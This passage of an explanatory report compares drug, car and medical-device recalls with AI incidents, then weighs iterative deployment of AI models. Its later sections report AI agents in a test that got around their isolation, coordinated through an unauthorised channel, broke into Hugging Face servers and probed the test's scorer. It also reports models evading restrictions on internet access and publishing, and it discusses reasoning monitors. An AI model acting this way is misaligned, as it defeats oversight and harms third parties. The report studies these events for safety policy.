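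First reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. An early first report did not lead to faster action either. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that the delay is partly due to how hard it is to prove that a drug caused the harm. In 71 per cent of withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which usually describe individual patients without a comparison group.

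There are some signs that withdrawals have become faster. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 per cent came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. However, the sample includes only drugs withdrawn by 2013, so it misses the slowest withdrawals of recently launched drugs and makes their delays look shorter.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows that a warning can be public for years before the drug is withdrawn. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. A Merck trial of 8,076 arthritis patients, published in November 2000, found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that, without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether Vioxx harmed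 the heart or naproxen protected it. The researchers suggested the second explanation. In February 2001, FDA staff prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but the agency required Merck only to add precautions to the label.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, nearly four years after it published the trial. By then another trial, with a placebo group, had found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* later found that European patient records showed a strong association between Vioxx and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. The records contained only 49 heart attacks among Vioxx users that year, and the researchers already knew what to look for. Still, someone analysing the records at the time could have raised the alarm four years before the withdrawal.

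More than 80 million people took Vioxx. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies this number by the excess risk found in a trial to estimate a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that someone who took Vioxx for two weeks had the same added risk as a trial patient who took it for years. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by Graham and colleagues of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States alone, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

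Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx was complete soon after the company decided on it, because pharmacies stopped selling the drug and patients' supplies ran out. From 2005 onwards, the European records show no heart attacks among people taking it.

### Vehicles

General Motors (GM) took about 11 years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. In 2003 a GM service technician saw a Saturn Ion stall while being driven and reported that the weight of the keys had worn out the switch, according to CNNMoney's *GM*. When the switch slipped, the engine cut out and the airbags could fail to inflate. Washington Examiner's *10 key events in GM's ignition switch recall* reports that GM had approved the switch in February 2002 even though its supplier said it did not meet GM's specifications. GM initially acknowledged 13 deaths, the first on 29 July 2005, and later paid compensation for 124.

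GM's investigators were still looking for the cause in 2013. An engineer had changed the switch between model years, and GM learned of this only when an expert for a law firm suing the company X-rayed two switches and found that they differed. Even then, GM's recall committee did not hear about the fatal accidents for several more months, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A company whose supplier changes an AI model without changing its name could have similar trouble tracing a fault.

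On 7 February 2014 GM told regulators that 619,122 cars had the ignition switch defect (Public Radio East's *Timeline* (2014)), and the recall soon grew to 2.6 million. The US government fined GM a record $35 million for reporting the problem late (Washington Examiner's *Key events in GM's ignition switch recall* (2014)), or about $13 per recalled car.

Many owners never take a recalled car to a dealer for repair. *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a report from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, found that major manufacturers had repaired 61 per cent of the vehicles they recalled from 2010 to 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84 per cent where the oldest vehicles were no more than three years old and 34 per cent where they were at least ten.

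Fewer vehicles also seem to get repaired when the repair is delayed. Manufacturers fixed about 67 per cent of vehicles when they offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, and about 45 per cent when the repair took a year to arrive. NHTSA suggests that some owners lose interest after learning that parts are unavailable, though it cannot measure this.

The largest US car recall involved Takata airbag inflators, which could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. The first known rupture was in 2004, and Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. By November 2014, when regulators demanded nationwide recalls, carmakers had repaired about 6 per cent of the affected vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014).

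Carmakers had replaced 18 million of 43 million recalled Takata airbag inflators, or 42 per cent, by September 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017). By January 2021, they had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of 67 million, or 75 per cent, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Drivers remained at risk throughout, and US deaths linked to the inflators rose from four in November 2014 to 15 in December 2018. Shepardson's *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (2018) gives the later figure. Some of the added deaths may have happened before November 2014 but been linked to the airbags only afterwards.

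In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had concluded that its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention. Tesla began sending out a software update over the internet that month, so cars could receive it within days without a visit to a dealer. But NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, after crashes into emergency vehicles that went back to January 2018. In April 2024 it opened another investigation into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

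### Breathing machines

Philips Respironics made ventilators and machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night. The foam that reduced their noise could crumble, and users might then inhale particles or chemicals.

An FDA inspection report (2021) lists complaints from 2014 about the foam in Philips devices and an email to the foam's supplier from October 2015. According to a test report from August 2016, foam of this type held up poorly in heat and humidity. Philips opened an inquiry in April 2018 but covered only one line of ventilators, rated harm as unlikely and closed the inquiry after ten weeks. A wider investigation began in June 2019, and by December 2020 a risk assessment had found a "significant biological risk". Philips told the FDA in April 2021 and announced the recall of about 15 million devices in June. The inspection report contains an inspector's observations,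 not a final FDA ruling.

Accounts differ on when Philips recognized the problem with the foam. TGA's *Concise statement* (2025), a court filing by Australia's medicines regulator, alleges that the company knew by November 2015 that the foam could degrade. Philips says that it handled complaints mainly case by case and realized the issue might be significant in early 2021. The inspector's dates don't fully match either account. By the time tests suggested that degraded foam could damage cells and DNA, staff had known for years that the foam degraded, but they could have ordered those tests much sooner.

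The relevant complaints were also hard to find among the others. The inspector searched Philips's complaints since 2008 for words such as "foam", "particles" and "black" and got more than 222,000 results. Philips analyzed its complaints and confirmed 1,254 cases of foam degradation from 2014 to April 2021. It sent the FDA only 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021, then more than 20,000 after it announced the problem, according to Sleep Review. In 2018, it had also introduced a procedure for replacing foam in some ventilators without telling the agency, MedTech Dive reports.

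Philips planned to finish the repairs in about 12 months. Nearly three years after the recall, they were still unfinished, and a US court order required a plan for completing them. Philips now reports that it has dealt with more than 99 per cent of "actionable" registrations for sleep machines. That figure excludes owners who never registered or whose details are incomplete. Its work on the ventilators continues.

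Some repairs caused new faults. According to the FDA, certain repaired sleep machines had the wrong serial numbers and could deliver treatment meant for another patient. The FDA also said the new foam in some ventilators could come loose and block the air. The recall left patients short of machines for almost two years. Philips says later tests indicate that the sleep machines were not expected to cause appreciable harm. If that is right, the shortage may have harmed some patients more than the original foam would have.

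### The cases side by side

The table applies the four dates to the older recalls and to the AI cases from earlier sections.

| Case | First sign | Recognition | Decision | Completion | First sign to decision | Decision to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | November 2000 | September 2004 | September 2004 | By early 2005 | Nearly 4 years | About 3 months |
| GM switch | 2003 | 2013 | February 2014 | No firm date | About 11 years | No firm date |
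| Takata airbags | 2004 | 2008, for a few cars | November 2014, nationwide | 75% by January 2021 | About 10 years | Over 6 years |
| Philips machines | 2014 | 2015 or 2021 (disputed) | June 2021 | Unfinished in April 2024 | About 7 years | Nearly 3 years at least |
| Tesla Autopilot | January 2018 | August 2021 at the earliest | December 2023 | Update began in December 2023 | Nearly 6 years | Began at once |
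| GPT-4o flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 27–28 April | 29 April | About 3 days | About 2 days |
| Claude routing fault | Early August 2025 | Late August | 4 September | 16 September | About a month | 12 days |
| Grok images | 17 December 2025 | By 5 January 2026 | 8–9 January | Unfinished in February | About 3 weeks | Over 3 weeks |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 9–12 June 2026 | Disputed | 12 June | 12 June | At most 3 days | Hours |

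Even if GM, Philips and Takata could have repaired every unit remotely on the day of the recall decision, GM's drivers would have had the faulty switch for about 11 years after the first sign of the problem, and Philips's patients would have used the foam for about seven. Takata's customers would have gained the most from remote repair, because carmakers spent more than six years replacing inflators after the nationwide decision. Tesla's recall had a similar delay before the decision, with nearly six years of warnings, but its update began immediately afterward.

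GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's routing fault also lasted longer before the decision than after it.

Remote correction does not always fix the whole problem. Grok still produced sexualised images weeks after the first restriction, and CrowdStrike's customers spent days restoring their computers after the company withdrew its faulty update. A product pinned to an old model keeps that model's faults, like a car whose owner ignores the recall letter. Downloaded open weights are even harder to recall, because the developer has no list of owners to contact.

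The AI companies also recognised and acted on these faults much faster than the manufacturers did, which remote updates cannot explain. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery and complained publicly, whereas a Vioxx patient who had a heart attack could not tell whether the drug had caused it.

Comparing only durations also makes the AI cases look smaller than they were. If all 2.6 million GM cars had been on the road for ten years, their exposure would have been about 9.5 billion car-days. GPT-4o's 500 million weekly users over four full days give 2 billion user-days. Both figures are upper limits, since GM sold the cars gradually and many people do not use ChatGPT every day. By this measure, the GM fault had only about five times the exposure, although it lasted about 900 times as long. However, a day with a faulty ignition switch is much more likely to kill someone than a day with an overly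 flattering chatbot.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An ignition switch can be checked against a specification, but there is no agreed standard for how often a chatbot may flatter users or be jailbroken. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5 largely because neither could point to a threshold the model had crossed. A clear specification is not enough by itself, though. GM's supplier had told the company that the switch did not meet its specification before the first car went on sale.

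Engineers can take a recalled airbag inflator apart and test it, and a mechanic checking the repair only has to confirm that the new part is in place. The person checking an AI recall has to estimate a failure rate, because a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt and from one attempt to the next.

Drug companies have to run clinical trials before they can sell a medicine, and carmakers have to meet safety standards. AI companies also run tests, but they largely choose what to measure. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, for example, was closer to a test of whether users liked the model than of whether it harmed them.

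Vioxx is the older case most like a harmful chatbot. The tablets were made as Merck intended, and the heart attacks they caused are also common among people who take no drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* notes that systems based on voluntary reports are poor at detecting extra cases of common conditions, and that more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its users, few of them or their doctors would think to report it.

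### Slow AI cases may not have appeared yet

In Onakpoya and colleagues' sample, half of the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 had been on sale for at least ten years before the first withdrawal. ChatGPT had been on the market for only about four years by December 2026, so a flaw that takes ten years to recognise would still be in the product and missing from any table of AI withdrawals.

The known AI cases are mostly faults that users could see and that companies could fix quickly. Companies also choose which faults to describe in public. The older cases have the opposite bias, because GM, Takata, Vioxx and Philips became famous partly for their delays. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 3,934 recalls in the five years to September 2024, few of which made headlines. The gap between AI and other products is therefore probably narrower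 than the table suggests.

### Which recall institutions could work for AI

Adverse-event databases collect reports of problems that look isolated to the people reporting them. The FDA reviews 2 to 4 million reports about medical devices a year and publishes redacted versions, so a doctor can check whether others have seen the same problem. California and New York have also adopted a duty to report for AI, but they plan to publish only anonymised summaries instead of a public database of reports.

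A public AI database could record the model version, the date and the type of harm, but not the conversation. It would miss most harms, as drug databases do, and its totals would rise with publicity. Philips's reports rose from 30 to more than 20,000 after the announcement, which does not mean that the danger from the foam grew in proportion.

**Tracing** lets a manufacturer find the defective units. US carmakers have to write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect, then report the number of repaired vehicles quarterly for two years and annually for three more. An AI provider could similarly notify each API customer about a flawed model snapshot and publish the share of requests that still went to the old version. It already has customers' contact details because it sends them retirement notices, but it would need their help to find out which products had passed the flaw on to the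 public. The state reporting laws cover incidents, so they do not produce this kind of running count.

Regulators rarely use their authority to compel a recall. The FDA gained this power over medical devices in 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992, according to GAO. All 3,934 recalls in GAO's count were formally voluntary, and manufacturers had identified the problem in 96 per cent of them. Some manufacturers may have acted because they expected the FDA to order a recall if they didn't, but the figures cannot show how many.

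The EU has gone furthest in giving an AI regulator the power to withdraw models, which the Commission holds. The "kill switch" proposal in the United States had not become law as of late July 2026.

The FDA can first order a manufacturer to stop distributing a dangerous medical device and to warn its users. The manufacturer can then argue its case at a hearing, after which the FDA can require a recall or cancel the order. A similar procedure for AI could have stopped access to Fable 5 just as quickly while giving Anthropic the evidence and a date to contest it.

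A regulator can use such a power only on a fault it knows about. In April 2021, the FDA learned of Philips's plans to act on the foam, more than five years after the company's email to its supplier. It learned of the 2018 ventilator procedure only when it inspected the factory. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, which may help it avoid similar delays, but it will need staff to read what companies send. FDA officials told GAO that they lacked the staff to close recalls within the agency's three-month target.

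## Whether wide release brings earlier warnings or larger harms

Companies and regulators can correct only the faults they know about, and OpenAI has long argued that releasing models is one of the best ways to find them. In this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a company releases a model, watches how people use it, and improves the safeguards before releasing a more capable one. If the early failures are mild, the public gets a warning without much harm. Critics object that the public is also harmed when the failures are more serious.

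### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that releasing models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The misuse was often different from what the company had feared most, and real use exposed weaknesses in its tests.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, which would let developers learn from each one how to make the next safe. If progress is gradual, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

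The post presents GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of the company's older, more cautious approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". Withholding GPT-2 at first need not count against iterative deployment, because a company can start cautiously and still learn from release.

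OpenAI also acknowledges in its post that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and says it may restrict a very risky model to trusted users or secure settings. Its disagreement with its critics is therefore mostly about how widely and how soon to release a model.

### The case against

Users are the first to encounter a new failure, and most of them never agreed to test anything. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and users had no particular reason to be on guard. Someone harmed by a chatbot this year also gains little from better safeguards next year.

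Users may already depend on a model by the time a flaw in it becomes known. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. Users who depend on a model can make it harder to withdraw, as those who campaigned for GPT-4o's return did.

Rapid releases also leave less time to learn from each model. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI's most far-reaching capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow. They recommend continuous monitoring that can detect sudden jumps, because extrapolating from past trends would miss them.

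David Robinson made a broader objection in The Atlantic in October 2026, just after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He wrote that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he expects these failures to become more serious as models become more capable, and that after a severe enough failure there may be no second attempt.

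### Which kind of failure comes first?

A small calculation helps to test both arguments. Suppose a released model has m mild failures a year and s severe ones, which occur at random and independently of each other. Then:

**chance that a mild failure comes first = m ÷ (m + s)**

**expected mild failures before the first severe one = m ÷ s**

If there are nine mild failures and one severe failure a year, the chance that a mild one comes first is 90 per cent. On average, nine mild failures come before the first severe one.

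Giving the model ten times as many users multiplies the rates of warnings and severe failures by ten. The first warning therefore comes sooner, but it is no more likely to come before the first severe failure. Wider release also leaves less time to act on the warning.

Suppose the developer needs 30 days after the first mild failure to correct a fault that causes both mild and severe failures. The chance of no severe failure in those 30 days is e^(−30s/365). Multiplying this by m/(m + s) gives the chance that the correction comes before any severe failure.

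| Number of users | Average wait for a mild failure | Average wait for a severe failure | Chance that a mild failure comes first | Chance of a correction before any severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the original | 406 days | 10 years | 90% | 89% |
| Original | 41 days | 1 year | 90% | 83% |
| Ten times the original | 4 days | 37 days | 90% | 40% |

A larger audience reports a fault sooner but does not speed up the repair. With ten times as many users, the developer would have to fix the fault in three days instead of 30 to restore the original 83 per cent.

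These figures favour a gradual release, but if the model reaches only a tenth of the users, the developer waits more than a year on average for its first warning. Few companies would hold a model back that long while competitors released theirs. If AI spreads slowly through consequential work, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, severe failures there would also come more slowly, leaving more time for corrections.

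### When mild failures give no useful warning

The calculation assumes that correcting the mild failures also prevents the severe ones, which may have a different cause. If the mild failures are invented book titles and the severe one is an agent deleting a hospital's records, correcting the first will not prevent the second. If only a fifth of severe failures share a cause with the mild ones, even a perfect correction of the mild failures lowers the rate of severe ones only from 1 a year to 0.8.

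Developers may also fail to recognise the mild failures. If they recognise only one in ten, their chance of getting a usable warning before the first severe failure falls from 90 per cent to 47 per cent. If they notice every mild failure but need five before they accept there is a pattern, the chance is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent.

A 10 per cent chance that a severe failure comes before any mild one may be tolerable if the developer can repair the damage. It is much harder to accept if nobody can undo the harm, or if the model has open weights and the developer cannot correct the copies. The risk also accumulates over successive models, and across ten with the same odds, the chance of this happening at least once is 65 per cent.

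If Robinson is right about growing capability, a mild failure becomes less likely to come before a severe one. If severe failures rise from one a year to three while mild ones stay at nine, the chance of a mild failure coming first drops from 90 to 75 per cent. A company that relied on its experience with earlier models would overestimate its chance of getting a mild failure first with the next one.

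### What GPT-4o's flattery shows

GPT-4o's flattery supports the case for iterative deployment better than most failures. Users complained about the April 2025 update immediately, while The New York Times reported on mental health crises among ChatGPT users only later that year. The mild and severe problems may have shared a cause, since a model that flatters users may both praise a bad business idea and agree with a delusion.

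But the public may not have heard about these harms in the order they happened. A user can post a ridiculous answer within minutes, while a family may need months to find a relative's conversations and a newspaper may need even longer to check them. Some of the crises may have begun before the April update.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the update, so public use did not provide the first warning. The public added pressure to act, but this worked only partly because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

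A single case is also weak evidence of how often mild failures come first. Seeing a mild failure come first once raises the odds that this happens 90 per cent of the time, rather than half the time, by a factor of only 1.8.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a serious failure happened without any public release. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model the company had not intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

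OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

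The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many were working on tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among those 198.

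Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This was about ten days after OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

Milder failures came before the break-in, as proponents of iterative deployment would hope, but people in different parts of the company each saw only some of them. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one weakness and rebuilt the affected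 service, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

The evidence for these missed warnings comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response. METR's team spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts, though it said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said these removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

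Withholding a model does not guarantee that the public will be safe from it. But the break-in does not show that the same model would have behaved as badly in a public product. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt reduced the model's tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. The company had left such protections out of the original tests to measure what its models could do. Its monitors of the models' reasoning were also off during those tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what had happened.

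### What developers and critics concluded

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day the company's investigators connected its agents to the break-in. It describes problems with a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI had let some staff use. In one case the model got around its restrictions and uploaded its work to a public website, despite instructions to post the results only on the company's internal chat.

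OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access. The company wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the deployment was limited to monitored use by its own staff, so it is better evidence for starting small than for releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people. Even then, OpenAI could not undo all the effects by quickly closing the public submission, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

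After the break-in, OpenAI began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools during tests or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September Altman said that OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, detailed arguments that a step is safe, before major training runs. Earlier safety frameworks had concentrated on finished models awaiting release, according to The Free Press Journal's *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, so in that case the company acted on a warning without waiting for public use.

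The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. That could help a company connect warnings that separate teams have seen. Dean Ball, a policy specialist who joined OpenAI, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that companies will increasingly make their most consequential decisions before any public release, and that rules that apply only from deployment do not cover those decisions.

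Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He argues that OpenAI's repairs were not enough, citing a later failure in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. According to Globes, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although it was supposed to. But airlines also learn from accidents and near misses, so his comparison is a better argument for stronger protection before a failure than against learning from one.

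OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In a podcast on 5 October, Altman said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide how widely to use it. He said he could not promise that there would be no large cyberattacks or scams, but that he would not accept a truly catastrophic risk, such as a severe loss of control over AI, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Sam Altman* reports. A company can keep to that limit only if it knows which kind of failure to expect before it trains or releases a model, but Robinson argues that current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after deployment.
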